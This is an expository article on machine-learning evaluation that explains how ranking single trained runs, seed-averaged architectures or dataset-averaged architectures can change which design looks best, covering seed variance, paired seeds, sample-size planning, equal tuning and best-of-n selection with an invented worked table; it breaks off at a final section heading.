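# Ranking architectures or ranking trained models: how averaging over seeds, folds and datasets changes which one looks best

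## What is being ranked: runs, architectures and three levels of aggregation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training algorithm starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Researchers who propose a new network design usually support it with a table of scores in which it beats older designs. But training involves chance, so training the same design twice gives two networks with different scores. A researcher who has trained several designs several times each must therefore decide what one row of the ranking represents: a single trained network, a design's average score over repeated training runs, or its average over several datasets as well. This choice is the *level of aggregation*, and it can change which design ranks first even when the underlying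 scores stay the same.

### Architectures, runs and seeds

An *architecture* is the design of a network, meaning its layers and how they connect. ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, is an architecture that anyone can build from the published description. Trained weights are not part of the architecture. A *run* is one training of an architecture. We also use the word for the resulting trained model, which has its own fixed weights.

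People call both the architecture and the trained run "the model". Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, reserved "model" for one set of weights. They used "learning approach" for everything that produces those weights: the architecture, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the loss function, which measures the error that training reduces. They objected that organisers of research competitions find the best model and then announce that its approach is the best. That conclusion does not follow when the approach uses random numbers, because the winning team may have had a lucky draw.

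The randomness in training comes from a random number generator, and the *seed* is the number that starts it. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) explains that the generator typically sets the initial weights. It may also determine which examples the network sees together in one training step and which units are switched off by dropout, a technique that switches units off at random during training. In an experiment with small agents that search a grid for a ball, *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) identified each run by its architecture and seed alone. Repeating a seed on one laptop processor in that experiment reproduced the weights bit for bit. Bethard warns against counting on this because TensorFlow, a widely used software library, has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

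### Datasets, splits and folds

A *dataset* is a collection of examples, usually with the right answer attached to each. Researchers normally split it into three parts. The algorithm fits the weights to the training set. Researchers use the *validation set* (or development set) to make decisions along the way, such as when to stop training or which of several runs to keep. They use the *test set* only at the end, to compute the score that goes into the table. They keep the sets separate because choosing anything by looking at a set of examples makes the score on those examples too flattering.

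With a small dataset, a single fixed split wastes examples, and the score depends heavily on which ones are in the test set. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which divides the dataset into, say, ten parts and trains ten times, each time testing on a different part and training on the rest. Each of these ten splits is a *fold*. In *HARENA*, a benchmark for recognising what people are doing from the sensors they wear, Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) divided the participants of each dataset into at most ten groups and tested on each group once, after training on everybody else. They used a fifth of the remaining data as a validation set to decide when to stop training.

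Each new fold requires training the network again, which produces a new run. A new fold changes the examples the network is trained and tested on, whereas a new seed changes only the randomness in training on the same examples.

### Why two runs of one architecture score differently

If only the seed changes, and the architecture, data and settings stay the same, the network starts from different weights and sees the examples in a different order. Even small differences grow early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly, and continued training both with exactly the same randomness. When they made the alteration early, changing a single weight was enough for the copies to reach different solutions. The error rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights, which showed that the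 networks were in separate low-error regions. The same alteration later in training did not have this effect.

If a disturbance that small is enough, its source should hardly matter, and the measurements in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fit this. For a language model with 300 million weights, the standard deviation of the final loss (roughly the typical distance of a run from the average) was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure rests on five runs, so the values are rough, but varying both together gave hardly more spread than varying either alone.

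Two different solutions can still have nearly the same score. How much scores vary depends on the task and the metric. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares two cases. In an earlier experiment by Picard, 50 seeds of one image classifier differed by at most half a percentage point in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. In certified robustness, the share of inputs for which one can prove that small changes to the input don't change the model's answer, the best and worst of only ten seeds differed by 83 points.

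Even a small spread between runs matters if the gaps between architectures are also small. In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) trained a ResNet 74 times on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The middle half of the runs spanned about 0.98 points of accuracy, while successive published results on that dataset typically differed by 0.86 points. An improvement of that size was therefore no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs of the same network.

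The *noise floor* is the size of the gap that arises by chance between repeated runs of one unchanged architecture. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares finding it to calibrating an instrument, as when someone measures the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length.

The spread between seeds, or *seed variance*, differs from *evaluation noise*, which is the variation in one trained model's measured score when it is tested again. Reveron-Fonseca's agents choose their actions partly at random, so the same weights on the same map can succeed once and fail the next time. An image classifier that gives a fixed answer to each picture in a fixed test set has practically no evaluation noise but still has seed variance.

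Scores also depend on random choices other than the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Resampling the training and test examples changed the score most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the data.

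### Three operations on one table

Each score is labelled by its architecture *a*, dataset *d*, fold *f* and seed *k*, and can be written as *s(a, d, f, k)*. The scores form a table with one row per run, and the three levels of aggregation are three ways of using this table. Dietterich (1998) distinguished the questions behind these levels in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, with examples that still apply.

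Ranking runs means sorting the rows for a single dataset and fold. The top row is one particular set of weights, and this ranking is used to choose which model to deploy. Dietterich gives the example of a company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company trains a classifier and sells it as part of the instrument, so it wants the most accurate classifier it can find. The buyer doesn't care whether the same method would do as well a second time. Bajgar and colleagues accept this reasoning for models that are trained once and then used for a long time, such as machine translation systems.

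At the level of architectures, one averages over the seeds before sorting. With *K* seeds, the score of an architecture on a given dataset and fold is

$$\bar{s}(a,d,f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(a,d,f,k)$$

and the ranking has one row per architecture. This answers which architecture to train again. Dietterich imagines a mail program that learns to filter junk from the messages each user flags. The maker never ships a finished filter. The program trains a new one on every user's machine, and nobody will be there to pick the lucky runs, so the maker needs the method that usually turns out well.

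The third level also averages over the folds of each dataset and then over the datasets. It is used to judge which architecture is likely to do well on new kinds of data. Dietterich thought this was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in the field. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark of 101 datasets for predicting numerical quantities from tables, averages over the five folds first, so that each dataset contributes one number per model and metric. The folds of one dataset share most of their examples, so counting them as five independent pieces of evidence would overstate how much evidence there is.

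### A worked example

The following scores are invented. They cover three architectures, A, B and C, each trained with five seeds on each of three datasets. Every dataset has one fixed split, so fold labels are unnecessary. The entries are test accuracies in percent, with runs ordered from lowest to highest.

| Architecture | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78, 80, 81, 84, 92 | 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 | 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 |
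| B | 84, 85, 86, 87, 88 | 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 | 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 |
| C | 82, 83, 84, 85, 86 | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 73, 74, 75, 76, 77 |

The three operations give these results:

| Architecture | Best run, dataset 1 | Seed average, dataset 1 | Seed average, dataset 2 | Seed average, dataset 3 | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **92** | 83.0 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| B | 88 | **86.0** | 63.0 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
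| C | 86 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | **76.3** |

Sort the fifteen runs on dataset 1 and A comes first, with 92. A's next best run has 84, which is only as good as B's worst. Somebody who obtains the weights of the 92 run has the best model in the column. Somebody who reads about that run and trains A again should expect something nearer 83, and four of the five runs in the table ended at 84 or below. (The 92 is a test score. In practice the choice between runs has to rest on validation data, and the test score one can expect after choosing among *n* runs in this way, the best-of-*n* score, is a separate quantity.)

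Averaged over seeds, B scores highest on dataset 1, with 86.0 against 84.0 for C and 83.0 for A. Going by these averages alone, B is the architecture to train again on dataset 1, but it would take a statistical test to judge whether five runs each are enough to attribute the two-point gap to the architectures.

On the other two datasets B does worst of the three. It trails C by seven points on dataset 2 and by three on dataset 3. C has the highest average over the three datasets, at 76.3. B comes second, with 73.7 against A's 73.3, only because of its score on dataset 1. C looks like the best choice for a fourth dataset, although three datasets are little evidence for such a prediction.

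So A, B and C each win one of the three rankings, which measure different things. A paper can consistently report A's run as the best model on dataset 1 and recommend C to readers with data of their own. But it would be a mistake to give A's score of 92 as the reason for training A.

Every cell here holds five runs, so the averages are simple. If A had twenty more runs on dataset 1, averaging all of A's runs together would raise its overall score merely because dataset 1 is easier. Averaging within each dataset first gives the datasets equal weight, however many runs each has.

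### When the levels agree

The level of aggregation matters little when the gaps between architectures are wide and their order is the same on every dataset. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, for example, Huang (2026) trained three image classifiers 50 times on each of three datasets. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest seed average on every dataset (96.61, 79.34 and 67.82 percent), followed by ResNet-18 and then ViT-Tiny. Each gap between neighbours in this order was more than three times the larger of their two standard deviations.

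*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. It chose a single trained probe by taking the seed with the lowest validation loss, but compared architectures using each one's median seed. Choosing the seed typically lowered the test loss by 0.003. The difference between the best architecture, with a loss of 0.025, and a simple linear probe, with 0.064, was thirteen times as large.

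Huang's three classifiers did not share a training recipe. ResNet-18 used a different optimisation algorithm from the other two, and each had its own settings. The averages therefore rank combinations of architecture and recipe. Bethard argues that an architecture can produce a family of models, one for every choice of learning rate and other settings, and that runs differing only in their seed are a small and biased sample of that family. On this view, B's 86.0 in the invented table describes B under one recipe, and a better-tuned A might overtake it. The objection is fair, but it concerns how widely the average applies, and the seed average is still the relevant number for someone who plans to train B again with the same recipe.

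The best method often seems to differ between datasets. In HARENA, a network called CNN-HAR has the highest average over the 29 datasets, 74.4 percent on a score that weights all activities equally, but it comes first on only five of them. Random Forest, an older method built from decision trees, averages 70.0 percent and comes first on six. Eight different methods come first on at least one dataset. Burzer and colleagues trained each configuration with a single seed, so a narrow first place on one dataset may still be partly due to the seed, although averaging over the folds removes some of the effect of chance.

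## Planning the runs: what to vary and how many seeds to train

A researcher with a fixed computing budget can use it for more seeds, more data splits, more test examples or a longer search for good settings. The best division depends on the claim, and in particular on its *unit of replication*, which is what the researcher must sample anew for the claim to generalise. The unit is the seed if the claim is that B will beat A when somebody else trains both on dataset 1. To claim that B will also win on fresh data of the same kind, the researcher needs new data splits, and extra seeds on one split are no substitute.

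### Which sources of chance to vary

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data changed scores more than new initial weights or a new data order did. Their measurements remain a useful guide, although the networks were small by today's standards. The five tasks were classifying small photographs, labelling the object that each pixel of an image belongs to, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting how strongly a protein fragment binds to an immune system molecule. To resample the data, the researchers drew training examples at random with replacement and tested on examples that were not drawn.

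Much of the effect of resampling comes from the limited size of the test set. If a classifier errs with probability *p* on each of *n* independent test examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This formula came close to the spread in the three classification tasks. Architecture B in the invented table is 86 percent accurate on dataset 1, so a test set of 1,000 examples would give a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

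Hyperparameter search also adds randomness to the results. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search. The searches produced different values, and the resulting variance was on average as large as the variance from the initial weights.

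In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained one image generator with 25 seeds and produced ten sets of images from each trained network. They scored each set by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones. The standard deviation was 0.44 between networks and 0.14 between image sets from the same network. When they varied one source of training randomness at a time, the standard deviation was 0.34 for the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step, 0.29 for the initial weights and 0.22 for the data order. Independent sources would combine to 0.50, which is more than the 0.44 observed when all three varied, so the sources overlap. In a control, 24 runs that shared every seed and differed only through rounding in parallel hardware had a standard deviation of 0.047.

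Because the sources of variation overlap, there is little to gain from studying them one by one. It is simpler to draw new random numbers for everything in every run, as long as the seed controls every random part of the program. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the initial weights but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs of each design saw the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats its standard deviations as lower bounds.

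In some comparisons the seed hardly matters. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the activity of groups of neurons, retrained its three best architectures with additional seeds and found a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.0003. The standard error across its 39 recording sessions was about 0.015, fifty times as large. Adding recordings would therefore do much more to make that ranking secure than adding seeds.

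### Why extra seeds stop helping

Suppose a research group trains an architecture *k* times with different seeds but the same data split and hyperparameters. All *k* scores share whatever luck came with the split and the hyperparameters. If the test examples happen to be easy, every score is too high, and averaging does not remove the error.

To calculate the effect, imagine many groups that each do this with a split and a search of their own. Across groups, the score of a single run has variance *V*, and two runs from the same group have correlation *ρ*. The variance of a sum equals the individual variances plus the covariances of all pairs. Here there are *k* variances of size *V* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of size *ρV*. Dividing the sum by *k* to get the average divides its variance by *k*²:

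$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{kV + k(k-1)\rho V}{k^2} = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

As the group trains more seeds, the first term shrinks and the second grows towards *ρV*. With *V* = 4 (a standard deviation of two points) and *ρ* = 0.5, the variance of the average is 2.4 after five runs and 2.1 after twenty. It never falls below 2, the variance of the average of two fully independent runs.

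A group that trains every run on the same split with the same hyperparameters cannot see from its own scores how much those choices affected the result. The spread between its runs reflects only the seeds, and the standard error it computes from them falls towards zero as it adds seeds. That standard error is right for a claim about that split and those hyperparameters, but too small for any broader claim. Some of the luck shared by the runs cancels in a comparison, because an easy test set helps both architectures if both use it. The remaining luck favours one of them, as when a search happens to find unusually good hyperparameters for A.

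Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much precision is lost when runs share choices. Their reference procedure used a new data split, new seeds and a new hyperparameter search for every run. The other procedures took less compute because they searched once and reused the result. When only the initial weights varied, the average of up to 100 of these runs was at best as precise as the average of two reference runs. Varying the data splits instead raised the equivalent number of reference runs to between two and ten, depending on the task. Varying everything except the search raised it to between two and 100.

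The reference procedure, which repeats the search for every run, took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, while each procedure that searches only once took 21. With *T* trials per search, *k* runs need about *k* × *T* trainings if each run has its own search, but *k* + *T* if they share one. The single-search procedures all take the same computing time, so a researcher who already trains several seeds can also vary the splits and the data order without adding to it. Depending on the task, this can be nearly as good as repeating the search or much worse.

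### Whether to pair the runs

With *paired seeds*, two architectures train under the same random conditions, and the researcher subtracts their scores run by run. If the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation *r* across seeds, the difference within one pair has variance

$$V_D = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Independent runs have *r* = 0. A positive correlation reduces the variance because luck that raises both scores drops out of the difference.

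Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison much more precise when the two systems are nearly the same. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used a simulated economy in which a learning program sets taxes, with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for the outcomes reported. Basic income lowered the index of wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052 when the analysis used the pairs. Treating the same 44 runs as independent widened the interval to include zero. If the two versions have equal variances, an unpaired comparison needs 1/(1 − *r*) times as many runs to reach the same precision, which is ten times as many at a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation is negative, pairing gives a less precise estimate than independent runs.

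Sharma's two versions differed by a single policy instrument, and the same seed apparently led both to the same broad kind of tax policy. Two architectures usually differ more, with weights of different shapes, so the same seed gives them initial values that do not correspond. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from pairing initial weights across architectures, but still recommend pairing when in doubt. It still makes sense to use the same data splits and data order for any two architectures. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) gave all versions of a small language model with the same seed identical batches of text, and checked this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the first batch.

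The runs in the invented table can't be paired, because each cell lists them from lowest to highest. Subtracting A's 78 from B's 84, then A's 80 from B's 85, and so on would be a mistake, because sorting creates a strong correlation that didn't come from the training.

### How many runs

The number of runs follows from the spread of the difference and the smallest gap worth detecting. The average of *n* paired differences has a standard error of $\sqrt{V_D/n}$. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a gap once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark in 80% of experiments, the true gap *δ* has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, 2.80 in total. Setting $\delta = 2.80\sqrt{V_D/n}$ and solving for *n* gives

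$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V_D}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V_D}{\delta^2}$$

rounded up. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. For unpaired runs, $V_D$ is the sum of the two variances and *n* is the number of runs per architecture.

On dataset 1 of the invented table, B and C each have a variance of 2.5, so detecting a two-point gap between them takes ten runs of each. A has a variance of 30, so detecting a three-point gap between A and B takes 29 runs of each. Without the single run that scored 92, A's variance would be 6.25 and the calculation would give eight runs of each.

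Small pilots generally give imprecise estimates of how many runs are needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide for engineers, suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference. Even with ten pairs and normally distributed differences, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it, and the required number of runs is uncertain by the same factors.

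The formula also assumes that averages over runs are normally distributed. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained many combinations of network and dataset with 100 seeds each. Of the 122 score distributions they tested, 71 departed detectably from normal, and 39 did so substantially. Networks that forecast time series produced 37 of those 39, so the approximation is safer for image classifiers. The smaller network had the smaller standard deviation in 111 of 138 comparisons between forecasting networks, so a planner should run the pilot on every architecture rather than use one architecture's variance for another.

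Some researchers prefer to state the target as a *win probability*, the chance that a random run of one architecture beats a random run of the other. Noether's formula, which Bouthillier and colleagues adopted, gives 29 runs per architecture to detect a win probability of 0.75 with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each. Detecting a win probability of 0.55 at the same error rates requires more than 700 runs per architecture.

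A study of many variants can use each run to test several changes at once. Sengupta wanted to know which of five changes improve a small language model and trained 16 combinations of them with two seeds each. For every change, 16 of the 32 runs include it and 16 do not. Comparing the two halves estimates the change's effect on the loss with a standard error of 0.0013, although single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0036. The design cannot distinguish the effect of one change from the joint effect of the other four, however many seeds one adds. It did reveal that one change, a gate on the attention layers, helped only in some combinations. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added to the plain model but made practically no difference on average over the combinations.

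### Tuning each architecture equally

Runs used for tuning can't be used for extra seeds, but tuning too little can make a comparison of architectures misleading. Training a badly tuned network with five seeds gives a precise estimate of its performance at those settings, but doesn't show how well the architecture performs when tuned. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data, with up to 200 hyperparameter trials for each method on each dataset. In 92% of 731 combinations of method and dataset, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds.

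This result differs from the finding that a hyperparameter search adds only about as much variance as the initial weights, because the two figures come from different stages of the search. Omi and colleagues counted every setting they tried, including the bad ones, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues looked only at the settings each search ended with. Among the best quarter of Omi and colleagues' settings, the variation was comparable to that between seeds. For robot control, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. Omi and colleagues consider 25 to 50 trials a practical compromise.

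Architectures compared using the same hyperparameters can rank differently once each is tuned separately. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compared a hierarchical network called HRM with a transformer called T-L4 on text prediction. With standardised hyperparameters, T-L4's loss was lower by 0.199. After a search over eight settings for each, HRM's was lower by 0.235. The search used only one seed, so the new order may not hold with others. HRM's best learning rate was also the highest in its grid, so a wider search might have improved it further. Giving each architecture the same number of trials is fair only if the range searched for each one includes values that work well for it.

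The rule for choosing the winner of each search must also be the same for every architecture. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) examines what happens when researchers tune on the examples that produce the final score. It compares eight architectures on each of five datasets, with 30 repetitions and 30 hyperparameter settings per repetition, for a total of 36,000 trained models. When one architecture was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation data, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. When all architectures were tuned on the test set, this happened in only two cases, both involving a rival with nearly the same score. Unequal tuning can therefore distort a ranking more than a flaw that all architectures share. This does not justify tuning on the test set, which still inflated scores by up to 2.8 points.

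### A worked case: 30 paired seeds

Reveron-Fonseca followed nearly all of these steps in one comparison. The agents move around a small grid, see only a five-by-five patch of cells, and have 32 steps to pick up a red ball. One agent uses an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from step to step so it can remember, and the other uses an MLP, a simple network that receives only the current patch. Reveron-Fonseca trained both with the same 30 seeds and tested all 60 runs on the same 64 maps. On average, the LSTM succeeded on 84.0 percent of the maps and the MLP on 58.9 percent. The gap was 25.1 points, with a 95% interval of 20.8 to 29.5, and the LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one.

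To measure the evaluation noise that comes from the agents' partly random actions, Reveron-Fonseca had every trained agent play each map three more times. The analysis writes the outcome of seed *s* on map *m* in replay *r* as

$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}$$

where *μ* is the overall average, $a_s$ the quality of the seed and $b_m$ the easiness of the map. The term $(ab)_{sm}$ covers maps that suit one seed better than another, and $e_{smr}$ is evaluation noise. Each term has its own variance. Testing on 64 maps divides the last three variances by 64 but leaves the seed variance as it is. For the MLP the numbers are as follows, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

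| Source | Variance in one episode | Variance in a score over 64 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Seed-by-map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 0.0014 (new maps only) |

When the set of maps is fixed, only the first three rows apply, and evaluation noise makes up 37% of their total. Its share is 16% for the LSTM and 25% for the gap between the two. Most of the variation in the gap is therefore real variation between training runs, which only more seeds can average out.

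Putting the variance of the gap into the sample-size formula gives the number of paired seeds needed for each gap size. The lower rows of the next table use a yes/no outcome that studies of this kind often report: whether a run "acquires" the task, meaning it reaches a success rate of about 75 percent in two consecutive checks during training. For these rows, the gap is the difference in the share of runs that acquire the task.

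| Measure | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success, one evaluation | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Final success, three evaluations | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Task acquired, one evaluation | 24 | 93 | 369 |
| Task acquired, three evaluations | 12 | 46 | 183 |

Measuring the verdict takes so many seeds because a score near the threshold is turned into a yes or a no, and 76% of the verdict's variance is evaluation noise. Replaying the saved networks changed the verdict for eight of the 30 LSTM runs. Extra evaluations halve the number of seeds needed for the verdict, but reduce it only slightly for final success.

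Pairing runs by seed made almost no difference to the precision of the comparison in this experiment. The standard deviations across seeds were 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP, which would give a standard deviation of 12.0 points for the difference between independent runs. The seed counts in the table imply about 11.6 points for the paired difference, so the correlation between the two architectures' scores on the same seed was close to zero. This fits the expectation that the same seed has unrelated effects on different architectures.

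All these counts apply only to the 64 test maps. A claim about new maps must also account for the variance between maps, which adding seeds does not reduce. For the MLP's own success rate, this variance alone is too large to allow a 95% interval of plus or minus five points, however many seeds are trained. Estimating the gap between the agents that precisely takes 21 seeds for the fixed maps and 178 for new ones. By the same formula, doubling the number of test maps would reduce the 178 to fewer than 40. Adding maps takes far less compute here than training more seeds, since testing an agent on one more map takes only a few steps.

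### A real gap with a different cause

The results from thirty seeds leave little doubt that the LSTM beats the MLP, but they cannot show that it wins because it remembers past observations. The LSTM had almost four times as many weights and, unlike the MLP, could count the steps of an episode. Counting is useful in this task because the episode ends after 32 steps and the reward for finding the ball shrinks with time.

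In the second part of the study, Reveron-Fonseca trained more networks for longer, with 10 or 20 new seeds each, and tested them on 64 maps that none of the runs had used. Some networks also received the current time step (a clock) as an input.

| Network | Success on new maps (%) |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0 |
| MLP of the LSTM's size, with clock | 91.7 |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step, with clock | 91.5 |
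| Small MLP, with clock | 90.7 |
| MLP that sees the last four patches, with clock | 74.2 |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | 67.0 |
| MLP of the LSTM's size | 65.1 |
| Small MLP | 61.9 |

Erasing the LSTM's state lowered its success by 28 points on average, and the drop appeared on all 20 seeds. This drop alone does not prove that memory matters, because giving the erased network a clock restored 24 points even though it still could not remember anything it had seen. On the ten seeds that all networks shared, the clock accounted for 78% of the gap between the small MLP and the LSTM, and size accounted for 9%. The remaining 13% may come from remembering the scene or from some other advantage of the LSTM.

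The plan was to attribute the LSTM's lead to memory only if it beat the equally large MLP with a clock by at least 15 points. It led by 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.0. The new MLP's learning rate was tuned and the LSTM's was not, but this gave the MLP no advantage because the search chose the rate the LSTM already used.

Reveron-Fonseca added several of the controls after seeing earlier results, and all the evidence comes from one task. The clock also did not fix every network without long-term memory (the one with four patches is a counterexample). But the original explanation of a 25-point gap was mostly wrong, and running a thousand seeds of the original two agents would not have revealed the mistake. Researchers who want to credit a result to one feature of an architecture have to reserve part of their budget for versions that change only that feature.

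### From a pilot to a budget

The following procedure puts these decisions in order.

1. Write down the claim, its unit of replication, the score and the smallest gap that matters. Add the controls that the proposed explanation needs.
2. Tune every architecture with the same number of trials and the same rule, on validation data. Set aside the seeds used for tuning, as Reveron-Fonseca did.
3. Run a pilot that repeats each source of chance at least twice. For example, train both architectures with two seeds on each of five data splits. If testing involves chance, evaluate every trained model several times.
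4. Estimate the variance of the gap from each source, and divide each variance by the number of repetitions that the full experiment could afford.
5. Spend the remaining budget where it reduces the total most per hour, and fix the number of runs before starting them.

The fourth step needs only simple arithmetic. In the example with five splits, the gap is the difference between the architectures for a given seed and split. Half the squared difference between the two seeds' gaps on a split, averaged over the splits, estimates the seed variance of the gap. The variance of the five splits' average gaps, minus half the seed variance, estimates the variance from the splits. These estimates will be rough, so it is sensible to check whether the plan would still work with twice the estimated variance.

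Running time can change the decision in the fifth step. In Reveron-Fonseca's first experiment, training a pair of agents took about 11 minutes, and replaying both took about two more. Detecting a gap of five points in final success takes eight hours with either 43 pairs evaluated once or 36 pairs evaluated three times, so the replays save no time. For a gap of ten points in the acquisition verdict, the replays cut the time from 17 hours to ten.

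*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes a related calculation for language models that rate how appropriate a language learner's wording is. Repeating the same prompt on the same model was the easiest way to get more ratings but the least efficient use of the budget. Asking five times instead of once raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.74 to 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. Four ratings, one from each combination of two models and two prompts, reached 0.88.

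The architectures need not receive equal numbers of runs either. If runs are unpaired and each takes the same compute, it is most efficient to divide them in proportion to the architectures' standard deviations. On dataset 1 of the invented table, these are 5.5 for A and 1.6 for B. Detecting a three-point gap takes 58 runs split equally, but 34 runs of A and ten of B would do equally well.

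## Choosing one trained model: best-of-n scores and lucky runs

When a product needs only one set of weights, as Dietterich's blood cell instrument does, it makes sense to keep the best run and delete the others. Bajgar and colleagues consider this the only sound reason to care about the best run rather than the average. The best run's score is misleading in a table of architectures, because it depends on how many runs the researcher tried and how much those runs vary.

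### Ranking runs for deployment

One chooses a model by taking the run with the best validation score and measuring only that run on the test set. That run's test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on similar data.

If evaluation involves chance, the ranking also depends on how one summarises repeated evaluations. Dufour and colleagues scored ten sets of images from each of their 25 trained image generators, and got different winners when they ranked the generators by average score and by best score. People who use a generator will mostly see its typical images, so the average is the better basis for choosing a generator.

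Developers must not choose between seeds in differentially private training, which adds random noise to every update so that the finished model doesn't reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The seed determines this noise. As *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) explains, picking the seed by a rule that an attacker knows or can replicate makes the noise more predictable, which breaks the privacy guarantee.

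### Why the top run is a poor guide to its architecture

The more runs a researcher tries, the higher the best one is likely to score, even if the architecture stays the same. Bajgar and colleagues showed this with the AS Reader, a network that fills in a missing word in a passage from a children's book. They trained it with randomly chosen hyperparameters and picked the model that scored highest on validation data. The expected test accuracy of the chosen model was 61.3 percent with one run, 63.3 percent with five and 63.5 percent with twenty.

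The size of this effect depends on how much an architecture's runs vary. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared the best seed's AUC with the average seed's on 1,965 datasets. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one. For random forests, the best of five seeds was 0.012 above the average, and the best of 100 was 0.026 above it. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its training reaches the same solution from every seed. Comparing the two methods by their best of 100 seeds would therefore give random forests an advantage of 0.026 just because their runs vary more.

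Readers could correct for the number of runs if they knew it, but papers often leave it out. Bajgar and colleagues reviewed more than ten papers with results on the children's book task. None used a statistical test or a confidence interval, and most gave only the best model's score, without the number of runs. Of the 194 papers at a leading conference in 2017, only 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval". These counts are old, so they don't show how common these omissions are now.

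Researchers may not know how many runs they have effectively chosen from. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83. Hardly anyone tries 10,000 seeds on purpose, but a researcher who keeps adjusting a network draws new random numbers with each attempt, so even an adjustment that does nothing gives another chance at a lucky score. Picard adds that the major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and that reviewers favour high scores. Selection of lucky runs could plausibly inflate published results, though Picard did not measure how many are affected.

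A claim about a best run is also nearly impossible to refute. A hundred replications that score near 83 percent do not contradict a report that architecture A once reached 92 percent. Bajgar and colleagues argue that such a claim has little scientific interest because other researchers need to know how the architecture usually behaves.

Averaging over seeds greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it, because picking the architecture with the highest average is also a selection. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the largest of several sample averages is, in expectation, at least as high as the best true average, and usually higher. The 86.0 that puts B first on dataset 1 of the invented table is therefore probably slightly too high. An alternative is to choose the architecture with half of the runs and score it with the other half. That score tends to fall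 below the best true average, because the chosen architecture is sometimes not the best one.

### Deriving the best-of-n score

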